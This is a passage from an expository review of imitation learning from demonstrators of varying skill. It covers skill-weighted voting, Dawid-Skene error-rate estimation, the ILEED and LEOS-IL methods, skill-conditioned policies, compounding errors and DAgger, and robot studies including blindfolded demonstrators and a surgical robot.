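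The researchers next retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. For ratings under 1200, the share of best moves in these positions rose from 14 to 83 per cent. A lower temperature could not have done this, because the blunder was already the most probable move. The layer was retrained on the best moves, so the method depended on knowing which moves were good. Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and it is unclear whether a network trained only on weak players would contain the same information.

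### Voting, selecting and combining

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. These are voting, which they call skill denoising; selection, which relies on different people for different situations; and generalisation, which combines what different people know. They tested all three with simulated experts writing about a fictional world, so that the language models could not already know the answers. The facts had the form "the occupation of X is Y", and each of an expert's false beliefs was a fact with a name swapped for another of the same type.

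In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 experts knew any given fact, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. The experiment is an extreme case of scattered errors, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions.

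Selection can work even when errors are shared, provided that people mostly speak about what they know. This is the possibility that Proposition 1 excludes by assuming that everyone is equally likely to supply the action in every situation. Let g(a | x) be the share of recordings of situation x that come from demonstrator a, and r_a(x) be that demonstrator's expected reward there. For two demonstrators a and b, Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold if a copy that samples its actions is to beat both:

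$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\right] > 0$$

The copy can beat both a and b only if the person who does better in a situation tends to supply more of the recordings of it. The copy differs from a only when it acts like b, so it beats a only if b is better, on average, in the situations where the copy follows b. The same holds with a and b swapped, and adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

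The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better than b in every situation and supplies most of the recordings, the condition holds, but the copy still does worse than a because it sometimes acts like b.

In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different level of knowledge on each. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to the topics they knew. An expert with accuracy s on a topic included a fact on that topic with probability αs + (1 − α). An expert who knew nothing about a topic therefore never wrote about it at α = 1, but included a fifth of the facts that came up on it at α = 0.8. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of all the facts, a model that learned from enough experts reached nearly perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose with α.

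The experiment covered only values of α from 0.8 to 1, so even the least careful experts were fairly restrained. The false beliefs were again random substitutions, so voting probably also contributed to the result. People often keep to their specialities, but demonstrators who work through assigned tasks cannot choose to do so.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) tested selection with real people's chess games. Starting from a network with 50 million parameters, they made a separate copy of each of ten grandmasters, then joined the five best copies into one model. A small additional network, called a router, selects two copies to use at each point. Against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a win, the original network scored 54 per cent, the best single copy 66 per cent and the combined model 69 per cent. The combined model also beat versions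 whose five copies had learned from random mixtures of the same games, so the benefit came at least partly from keeping the players separate.

The combined model may have gained its 3-point advantage over the best copy by making fewer illegal moves rather than through better judgement about chess. A model lost immediately if it made an illegal move, and the ten copies completed only about 78 to 87 per cent of their games without one. When the researchers allowed only legal moves, the scores of the five best copies rose by 11 to 15 points. The combined model outperformed only the copies, not the grandmasters, whose games had an average rating of 2817. Any of the grandmasters would probably win almost every game against an opponent that the copies beat only slightly more than half the time.

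Generalisation is the only one of the three that produces answers none of the demonstrators could give. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that needed two facts, each known to a different expert. For example, a question might ask where a song's composer was born when one expert knows who the composer is and another knows the composer's birthplace. In this experiment the experts stated no false facts. A larger language model learned nearly all the single facts and was also trained on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. It answered 34 per cent of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing from how often names and relations appeared together. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60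 per cent, because each step then required only a fact that some expert had stated.

Voting can only choose among actions that the demonstrators already take, so it cannot devise new ones. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their chess results, which they attribute to the removal of errors and do not treat as evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. Even the generalisation experiment combined facts that the experts had supplied, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery.

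## The view that demonstrators should be weighted by skill

A plain vote counts the weakest demonstrator's choice as much as the strongest's. On the weighting view, this discards information, because a stronger demonstrator's choice is better evidence of the right action than a weaker one's. If a developer knows how often each demonstrator fails, an exact formula gives the weight each choice should have. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate skill from the recordings.

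### The best weights when skill is known

Suppose each case offers two actions, either of which is equally likely to be the right one, and the demonstrators make independent errors. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush showed how to combine their choices with the fewest mistakes. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, their rule gives a person with failure rate p the weight

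$$w = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

and takes the action whose supporters have the greater total weight. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule, because (1 − p)/p is the odds that the person is right.

| Demonstrator | Failure rate | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| B | 2% | 49 to 1 | 3.9 |
| C | 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 |
| D | 10% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
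| E | 12% | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 |

The rule works because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose A and B would stop at a junction while C, D and E would go. The odds for stopping are 99 × 49, or 4,851, and the odds for going are 19 × 9 × 7.33, or about 1,254. Stopping is therefore almost four times as likely to be correct, although three of the five people would go. Adding the weights gives the same result, with 8.5 for stopping and 7.1 for going.

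This is the only split of the five in which the weights overturn the majority. Weighting reduces the failure rate from 0.13 per cent for a plain vote to 0.085 per cent, a modest gain because the plain vote already works well here. The gain is larger when one person is much more reliable than the rest. If A fails in 1 per cent of cases and each of the other four in 20 per cent, a plain vote fails in 2.9 per cent. Under the log-odds rule, A is outvoted only when all four others disagree, and the failure rate drops to 0.75 per cent, which is better than A alone.

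*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that weighting two demonstrators by skill gives the same result as following the better one, since the weaker one can never win a disagreement. A demonstrator who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, so their choice counts as evidence for the opposite action.

A developer can apply the weights in training by multiplying each recording's term in the behaviour-cloning objective by its demonstrator's weight. If each person contributes equally and acts consistently, the policy then chooses the action that wins the weighted vote when it runs at low temperature. At temperature 1, however, it fails in 4.7 per cent of cases, not much better than the 6 per cent without weights, because it still copies everyone, mistakes included, and copies E almost half as often as A. A policy that samples its actions does best when A gets all the weight.

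The weights of the most reliable people are hard to estimate because these people fail so rarely. A person who makes no mistakes in a test gets an infinite weight and overrules everyone else, and B has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test of 50 cases. Berend and Kontorovich prove a guarantee for larger tests, but it would require about 19,000 test cases from A to ensure with 95 per cent confidence that all five weights are within 1 of their true values. The guarantee is conservative. A standard approximation puts the typical error in A's weight at about 0.3 after 1,000 cases, which is still a long test.

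They also analyse a cautious alternative for short tests, in which the weight is the estimated success rate minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but it can't make full use of one outstanding person. At the true failure rates, A to E would get weights of 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38, which are so close that the result always matches a plain vote.

### Estimating skill without knowing the right answers

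Demonstrators' skill is harder to measure when no one can check their answers. In medicine, for example, clinicians may disagree about a patient without anyone ever learning who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the right answers. The method alternates between estimating the right answers and using those estimates to update each clinician's error rates.

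This example shows one round of a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method, in which each person has a single success rate and both answers are equally common. Three people, X, Y and Z, each choose stop or go in five cases. The first estimate of the probability that an answer is correct is the share of the three people who chose it.

| Case | X | Y | Z | First guess | Guess after one round |
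|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | go | stop, 67% | stop, 85% |
| 2 | go | go | go | go, 100% | go, 96% |
| 3 | stop | stop | stop | stop, 100% | stop, 96% |
| 4 | go | go | stop | go, 67% | go, 85% |
| 5 | stop | go | go | go, 67% | go, 74% |

The next step scores each person by the average probability of their answers. X's answers had probabilities of 67, 100, 100, 67 and 33 per cent, so X scores 73 per cent. Y scores 80 per cent and Z 67 per cent. The log-odds rule turns these scores into weights of 1.01, 1.39 and 0.69, which give new guesses. In case 1, X and Y have a combined weight of 2.40 against Z's 0.69. The difference of 1.71 corresponds to odds of 5.5 to 1, so the probability of "stop" rises from 67 to 85 per cent.

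The method repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In this example, Y agrees with the others most often, so Y's estimated success rate rises towards 100 per cent, although five cases are far too few to justify such confidence.

The scores measure how much people agree with each other, giving more weight to agreement with high scorers. The same table would fit equally well if the opposite answer were right in every case and each person's success and failure rates were swapped. Starting from the majority's answers rules out this reversed solution, in effect by assuming that most people are usually right.

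Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the full model, which allows more than two answers and different error rates for each. Let q_k be the share of cases whose true answer is k, and let e_j(y | k) be the probability that person j answers y when the truth is k. If y_j is the answer that person j gave, then

$$P(\text{truth is } k \mid \text{answers}) \propto q_k \prod_j e_j(y_j \mid k)$$

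The multiplication is correct only if people's errors are independent given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. When people tend to make the same mistakes, models of this kind overestimate how accurate those people are, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes for laboratory tests.

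Dawid and Skene tried their method on 315 ratings of 45 patients by five anaesthetists, one of whom rated every patient three times. The ratings used a four-point scale, so the full model has to estimate 12 error rates for each anaesthetist, or 60 in all. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that such a flexible model often overfits small datasets, and describes simpler versions that need as few as one number per person.

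Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, reanalysed these ratings and found the original results suspiciously certain. Patient 36 received four ratings in category 3 and three in category 4, yet Dawid and Skene's method put the patient in category 4 with 100 per cent probability. Category 4 was the rarest rating, and all five anaesthetists agreed on it for only one patient, so the data contained little evidence of anyone's skill at recognising it. A revised method gave patient 36 a 73 per cent probability of being in category 3. Zhao and colleagues also showed that the original method makes no progress if it starts by assuming that every category is equally likely for every patient.

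Their criticism is only partly convincing. The original method multiplies the evidence from each rater, which is right if the raters err independently, whereas the revised method averages what each rater's answers suggest. Nobody knew the patients' true categories, so the comparison can't show which estimates were more accurate. The original method does need a sensible starting point, but Gao and Zhou (2013) later proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that a version of it finds the true answers at the best possible rate as data accumulate.

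Even small datasets can reveal large differences in skill. Zhao and colleagues simulated six raters who each classified 100 cases. Three had a success rate of 90 per cent and three had a rate of 50 per cent. Their revised method produced average estimates of 86 to 91 per cent for the better raters and about 50 per cent for the others. But the simulated errors were independent, and a gap of 40 points is far easier to detect than the one-point gap between A and B.

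They also applied the method to five neuropathologists who had classified 172 brain tumours. One recognised an estimated 100 per cent of anaplastic astrocytomas but only 52 per cent of glioblastomas, while another recognised 79 and 88 per cent respectively. A single expertise weight would misrepresent both of them, because which of them is better depends on the type of tumour.

### Estimating skill while learning the policy

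Estimating a demonstrator's skill is harder than estimating a rater's. Five pathologists can examine the same tumour, but two people steering a robot may never reach the same situation, and even if they do, several actions may be good. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, by Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, adapts skill estimation to demonstrators with a method called ILEED.

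ILEED describes each situation with a short list of numbers, f(s), which represent how much each of several skills matters there. It describes each demonstrator i with a matching list, ω_i, which represents how good the person is at each skill. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, which a standard formula turns into a skill level between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_i(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(s) \cdot \omega_i}}$$

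The method then assumes that each person follows the best policy, π*, to the extent of their skill and otherwise acts at random. With m available actions, the probability that demonstrator i takes action a is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{m}$$

The paper gives an example of two demonstrators, each strong in one skill and weak in the other. In a situation that needs only the second skill, the best policy takes one action 80 per cent of the time and two others 10 per cent each. The first demonstrator's skill there is 0.14, so they take the same three actions 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. For continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, ILEED instead widens the best policy's bell curves as a demonstrator's skill falls.

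Training jointly adjusts the estimated best policy and the numbers that represent each situation and demonstrator, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. When someone takes an action that the current policy considers unlikely, training can improve the fit by making that action more probable under the policy or by lowering the demonstrator's estimated skill. If skilled people in similar situations rarely take the action, lowering the estimate usually fits the data better. A person with a low estimate then has less influence on the policy. Where the policy still treats all actions as equally likely, a recording's influence is proportional to the demonstrator's estimated skill. If every skill level is 1, the method is the same as ordinary behaviour cloning.

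### When ILEED can recover the best policy

Recorded actions alone may not reveal how strongly the best policy favours one action. Suppose people take three actions 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. They could be following a policy with those probabilities perfectly, or they could be following an 80, 10 and 10 per cent policy with a skill of 0.57, which means they follow it 57 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. Both would produce the same frequencies.

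Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out the wrong explanation under certain conditions. Every demonstrator must have some chance of visiting every situation, the network must be able to represent the best policy, and the situation numbers must already be correct. Situations must also overlap in the skills they need, so that changing someone's estimated skill in one situation changes it in others. A false explanation that fits one situation will then usually fail in others. The condition on the situation numbers is hard to meet because ILEED normally has to learn them from the same recordings.

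ILEED assumes that people's mistakes are random slips. If that were true, a plain vote would remove them once there were enough recordings, though estimating skill would still help if recordings were scarce or if the policy sampled its actions. Consistent mistakes are harder to correct, and someone who keeps making the same mistake does not fit ILEED's description of a weak demonstrator.

### What ILEED achieved

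Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed rival methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7 per cent. Some of the settings used the robomimic recordings of operators fitting a square nut over a rod. The strongest rival was the behaviour-cloning policy with memory.

| Training data for Square | Policy with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3% | 46.7% |
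| Okay pair | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better pair | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

If ILEED's advantage came from giving weak operators less influence, it should have been largest in the most mixed dataset. It was zero there, but 7 to 8 points when both operators had the same grade. ILEED may have corrected for differences between the two operators in each pair, or its extra flexibility may have helped for a reason unrelated to skill. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

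A simulated experiment raises a similar doubt. In a grid world where an agent had to avoid obstacles, one of ten demonstrators almost always followed a trained policy and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, close to the trained policy's 0.95, while behaviour cloning earned 0.18. When all ten demonstrators were almost perfect, ILEED earned 0.94 and behaviour cloning still earned only 0.63. Much of ILEED's advantage therefore remained even with no weak demonstrators to discount.

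The best evidence for letting a demonstrator's estimated skill vary by situation, as ILEED does, comes from a course of three different tasks. Each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned 0.44 on average, and ILEED earned 0.70. A version with one skill level per demonstrator earned only 0.19, and a version that ignored who made each recording earned 0.10. When all three demonstrators were expert at every task, and so had no weaknesses to correct, ILEED earned 0.89, slightly less than the best demonstrator's 0.94. In the other experiments, letting estimated skill vary by situation did not help.

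ILEED can also rank real people, at least roughly. Beliaev and colleagues divided Lichess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their moves from endgames with only kings and pawns, but not their ratings. The estimated skill levels, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. The order was right, although the top two groups were almost indistinguishable. These estimates were also averages over large groups, and such averages are much easier to estimate than one person's skill from a few recordings.

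### Predicting who produced each action

Pan and colleagues object that real demonstrators do not act at random when they lack skill. A weak driver, for example, may habitually brake late in corners. Their 2026 method, LEOS-IL, assumes that each demonstrator's recorded actions come from a mixture of a good policy and a poor one, and that the poor one can follow any pattern. A demonstrator's expertise, α_i, is the share of their actions that comes from the good policy.

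The method begins with a task that requires no judgement of quality. A classifier looks at a situation and the action taken there and predicts which demonstrator produced them. Suppose two people contribute equally, with expertise of 0.9 and 0.1. Of all the actions that come from the good policy, 90 per cent belong to the first person. Of all those from the poor policy, 10 per cent do. If g is the probability that an action is good, the probability that the first person produced it is

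$$P(\text{first person}) = 0.1 + 0.8\,g$$

Solving this for g turns a prediction of who produced an action into an estimate of the action's quality, which the researchers call an optimality score. If the classifier gives the first person a 70 per cent chance of having produced an action, the action has a 75 per cent chance of being good. This works only because the two people differ in expertise. If both had an expertise of 0.5, every action would be equally likely to come from either of them.

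The expertise levels in this formula are unknown at the start, so LEOS-IL guesses them at random. It trains the scoring model with those guesses, then resets each person's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5. It repeats the training and resetting, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each person's reliability. If all the expertise estimates end up nearly equal, LEOS-IL starts again with new guesses.

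Even a perfect result leaves the mirror-image problem, because the data divide the actions into two groups without showing which group is better. In the two-person example, suppose the method gives the first person an expertise of 0.1 and the second 0.9, and treats every good action as poor and every poor one as good. It will predict who produced each action as well as it would with the values and labels the right way round. Starting from the majority, as Dawid and Skene did, would not help when most actions are poor.

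LEOS-IL therefore still needs some outside knowledge of quality. An expert judges a few recorded actions, and the method reverses all its labels if most of the labels on those actions are wrong. Pan and colleagues used five such queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. When the division is more than 99 per cent accurate, as in their easier test, judging almost any one action is enough to identify the good group.

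In the second stage, the learner practises in a simulator without ever receiving the task's true reward. Instead, its reward is higher when the scoring model rates its actions as more likely to be good. The scoring model keeps training on the recordings and learns to give low scores to the learner's early attempts. After each round, it also reselects the best recorded actions, until that set stops changing much. This gives the method a chance to correct mistakes from the first stage.

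### Results on simulated robots

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots, each with its own reward scale. They trained a policy for each robot, using an early version as the poor policy and the final version as the good one. Six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 actions, with expertise levels spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Robot | Poor policy | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good policy |
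|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL earned between 55 and 90 per cent of the good policy's reward. It did about as well as a standard imitation method that practised in the simulator and trained only on the good actions. In practice, nobody could separate the good actions from the bad so neatly. The estimated expertise levels were nearly exact, with average errors below 0.004.

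In a harder test, expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, so about nine in ten actions were poor. The first stage now mislabelled many poor actions as good. For the Ant robot, only 52 per cent of the actions labelled good were actually good after the first stage, compared with 98 per cent after the second. The final rewards were 5,932 for Ant, 7,335 for HalfCheetah, 195 for Swimmer and 2,962 for Walker2d. The expertise estimates for Ant were too high by about 0.1, but they ranked the six demonstrators correctly.

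The comparison with behaviour cloning and ILEED is not quite fair, because neither could train in the simulator. Their low scores are also averages over the last five saved versions of each policy. On Swimmer, the best versions of behaviour cloning and ILEED during training scored 329 and 345, both higher than LEOS-IL's final average. A developer without access to the true reward could not have identified those versions, but they show that cloning had learned the task at some point.

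The researchers also set the share of recorded actions that LEOS-IL treats as good to its true average, which a developer would not know. This was 50 per cent in the easier test and 10 per cent in the harder one. For Ant in the harder test, raising the setting to 15 per cent reduced the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and raising it to 20 per cent reduced it to 1,757. Lower settings did much less harm, so guessing too low would be safer than guessing too high.

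The more serious doubt is whether the method would work on people. All six artificial demonstrators shared one good policy and one poor policy, so their actions differed only in quality. Real operators also differ in how they hold an object, how fast they move and which side they approach from. A classifier can recognise people by these habits even when everyone is equally skilled. The scoring model might then separate two styles instead of two levels of quality, and the single expert query would label one style "good". Guo and colleagues found evidence that operators' habits can clash, which makes this a realistic concern. A natural next step would be to test the method on the robomimic recordings, which include known skill grades.

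ILEED and LEOS-IL both judge individual actions or people's general skill, whereas curation scores whole demonstrations.

### Training on everyone and asking for the best

Another approach keeps all the recordings at full weight but gives the network a label for each demonstrator's skill. The policy becomes π(a | s, c), the probability of action a in situation s for a demonstrator with skill label c. During training, c is the label of the person who made the recording. When the policy runs, the developer sets c to the highest label.

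Suppose A to E each have their own label. A perfect copy that samples its actions under A's label fails in 1 per cent of cases, as A does. The average failure rate from Proposition 1 no longer applies, because none of the copy's actions are sampled from the other four. Their recordings can still be useful in training, since a network can learn to recognise objects or threats from a weak performer's attempts. But using only one person's label gives up the benefits of a vote. If the five made independent errors, the log-odds rule would fail less than a tenth as often as the copy of A.

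In chess, a player's rating can serve as the skill label, as it does in Maia-2, the network that Jiao and colleagues studied. In over a million positions, raising the rating setting alone changed Maia-2's move from a blunder to the best move. The researchers selected these positions because they showed this change, so the count does not measure how much the label helps overall.

A high rating label can't give a network ability it lacks. When the chess network Allie imitated 2500-rated players without searching ahead, it played well below that level, probably because the label specified whose moves to predict but gave the network no way to calculate as those players do. A label of 3500 would be even less promising, because no human player has that rating and the network would have to extrapolate what such a player would do.

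The chess results also don't show whether labels work better than removing the weaker players' games from the data. A fair test would be to train one network on everyone's games with skill labels and another on the strongest players' games alone, then compare them under the same conditions. The answer probably depends on how many recorded games the strongest players have. If there are plenty, the weaker players' games may add little, but if there are only a few, the network may need the weaker players' games to learn the basics.

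Most text has no skill rating attached, so users of language models sometimes supply one in the prompt, for instance by asking for the answer a leading specialist would give. A model that only imitates text then produces writing like that which follows similar descriptions in its training data, and some of that writing comes from people who merely claim to be specialists. If self-described specialists are right 60 per cent of the time on some question, a model that copies them perfectly and samples its answers is also right 60 per cent of the time. Stronger praise in the prompt helps only if the authors who attract such praise are more accurate.

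A label can also describe a recording's outcome instead of who made it. For return-conditioned policies, the label is the total reward each demonstration earned, and the developer asks for a high total. In the example of A to E, the label could be "success" or "failure". Every successful recording contains the right action, so a policy conditioned on success would always be right in situations where at least one of the five had succeeded. It would do better than A without any estimate of skill, but someone has to record the outcome of every case.

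Outcome labels can mislead when luck affects the score. Suppose half the demonstrators choose a safe action that always earns 8 points, and the other half choose a gamble that earns 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recording with 10 points contains the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a score of 10 will always gamble and earn 1 point on average. Labels based on each demonstrator's average score over many cases would rank the safe group higher, because it averages 8 points and the gamblers average 1.

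## The view that a learner also needs its own results

Labels that mark recordings as successes or failures give only the results of the demonstrators' actions. On the feedback view, a learner also needs the results of its own actions, because it makes its own mistakes and gets into situations its demonstrators never recorded. Even if a developer knew that A was the best of the five demonstrators and trained only on A's recordings, the resulting policy could fail far more often than A.

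### How small errors compound

If a model learns to drive from many hours of recordings in which the driver stays in the centre of the lane, it has no example of how to steer back when it drifts slightly to the right. Its next action is then close to a guess, and a second error takes it further from anything in its training data. Models that copy very good drivers may be the worst affected, since a driver who never drifts never demonstrates a recovery.

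*π*0.6* (2025), an account by the robotics company Physical Intelligence of its own robots, cites compounding errors as the reason imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time but rarely one that succeeds every time. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also lists compounding errors among the reasons capable robots are not yet reliable.

If a copy makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its steps, independently of earlier steps, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. The effect of an error depends on whether the copy can recover from it.

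| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Average wrong steps if the copy recovers at once | Average wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 61% | 0.5 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 |

If every error ruined the task, the copy could make no more than about one error per 50,000 steps to match A's failure rate of 1 per cent over 500 steps.

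Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the share of situations on the demonstrator's own path in which the copy acts differently, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost over T steps, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

At each step, the chance that the copy makes its first error is at most ε. That error can make all the remaining steps wrong, and at most T steps remain. Summing Tε over T steps gives at most T²ε expected wrong steps, so a task twice as long can have four times as many. The last column of the table shows this growth for short tasks, from 1.3 wrong steps to 4.9.

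### Corrections on the learner's own attempts

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the driving example, the expert would say how to steer from the right-hand edge of the lane.

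With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, take a 500-step driving task with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If an expert driver can undo any error at a cost of 2, the extra cost is at most about 1, compared with 250 under the earlier bound.

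The improvement disappears if errors are irreversible. When a surgical robot cuts the wrong tube, even the best surgeon can't return the patient to the earlier state, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

Asking a person for the right action while a machine is in control is also awkward. According to *HG-DAgger*, which describes a variant for human experts, this can reduce safety and make the person's answers worse, because their inputs seem to take effect late. Many later systems let the person take over instead. *Compliant Residual DAgger* describes an interface that lets a person gently push the robot while its policy keeps running. A small number of these corrections raised success rates by over 60 per cent on two delicate tasks, book flipping and belt assembly.

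### A less pessimistic analysis

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the quadratic bound makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. The bound takes the error rate per step as given, but a longer demonstration also supplies more examples to learn from. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, summarise the newer result for a demonstrator who always responds to the same situation in the same way. With total reward of at most R and n demonstrations, the copy's shortfall is at most about

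$$\frac{R \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. The formula does not include the length of the task. If R is 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails, a 1,000-step task needs no more demonstrations than a 500-step one, provided the same set of policies serves for both. In effect, the error rate per step falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, so 61 per cent of the longer tasks are free of error, as with the shorter ones.

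Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, an expert's corrections cannot improve on this guarantee. So task length alone is not enough to justify feedback.

The result is less reassuring for a developer who wants a policy as reliable as A. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 per cent takes roughly 100 × log(|Π|/δ) demonstrations, and that logarithm is enormous for a large neural network. Real networks usually do much better than such guarantees, so the guarantee doesn't explain their reliability. Pooled demonstrators are also inconsistent, so the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n, and halving it would then take four times as many demonstrations. Zisselman and colleagues also point to negative results for continuous actions, which include most robot movements.

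### Demonstrators who saw less

If recovery matters this much, the most efficient demonstrations may not be the best ones to copy. Zisselman and colleagues tested this by hiding information from the demonstrators. In their main experiment, a person steered a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape, guided by images from cameras on its wrist. In one condition, the person saw the full images. In the other, software masked the hole, so the person had to turn the peg and try different angles until it fit. The recordings kept the unmasked images in both conditions, so the policies trained on them differed only in the behaviour they copied.

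Searching took longer, with the star-shaped peg taking an average of 166 steps when the hole was masked and 69 with a clear view. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations per shape and trained policies with memory, because a policy without it could not fully copy a search. They also tested a cruder blindfold, which added random noise to the whole image. The policies learned from two shapes, a square and a star, and had 24 attempts at each shape in the test.

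| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The policy trained on masked demonstrations was almost perfect on shapes it had never seen, while the policy trained on clear-view demonstrations failed about four times in five. The first policy also did better on the two training shapes. Zisselman and colleagues attribute this to the searching behaviour, which helps the robot cope with changes in lighting and errors in its own movements.

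The row for "some noise" is the strongest evidence against the weighting view. These demonstrators were slightly less reliable than those with a clear view, but the policy trained on their recordings was far better. A method that gave more weight to success or speed would have favoured the clear-view recordings.

A second experiment used a video game in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Twenty volunteers played every level twice, once with the full map and once seeing only the area around the mouse. After training on 2,000 recordings from 100 levels, the policy that copied the restricted players scored 6.37 out of 10 on new levels, while the policy that copied the fully informed players scored 3.35. The restricted players took nearly twice as many steps, which gave their policy more data. But a policy trained on 4,608 recordings from fully informed players, with slightly more steps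 in total than the restricted players' recordings, still scored only 3.65, so the extra data doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers explain this with a bound on the error in new tasks. One term in the bound is proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I is the amount of task-specific information the demonstrators use. Demonstrators who can't see the whole map of a maze use less of this information, because they have to search in a way that works in many mazes instead of taking a route that works only in that one. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrators act badly, as the heavy noise did.

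The study is limited as evidence about real demonstrators. The researchers made the peg demonstrations themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. They also varied what people could see, not how skilled they were, so the results don't show that a weak operator teaches better than a strong one. Finally, searching was harmless in both tasks. In surgery, testing several tubes to find out which one to cut could injure the patient, so a surgeon who did this would be a terrible model to copy.

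### A surgical robot trained to recover

A safer way to provide examples of recovery is to stage the errors. Kim, Chen and colleagues did this in *SRT-H* (2025) for a robot that performs part of a gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each of two tubes, usually the duct and the artery, and cuts each tube between the clips. All 17 steps have to succeed, so a robot that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete the procedure only 84 per cent of the time.

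The demonstrators were two research assistants without clinical jobs who had been trained by a surgical resident, according to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which documents the training data. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, calls them surgeons. The two assistants made about 13,200 standard demonstrations and 5,200 recovery demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. One of them made 94 per cent of the recordings, so the robot mostly copied one person.

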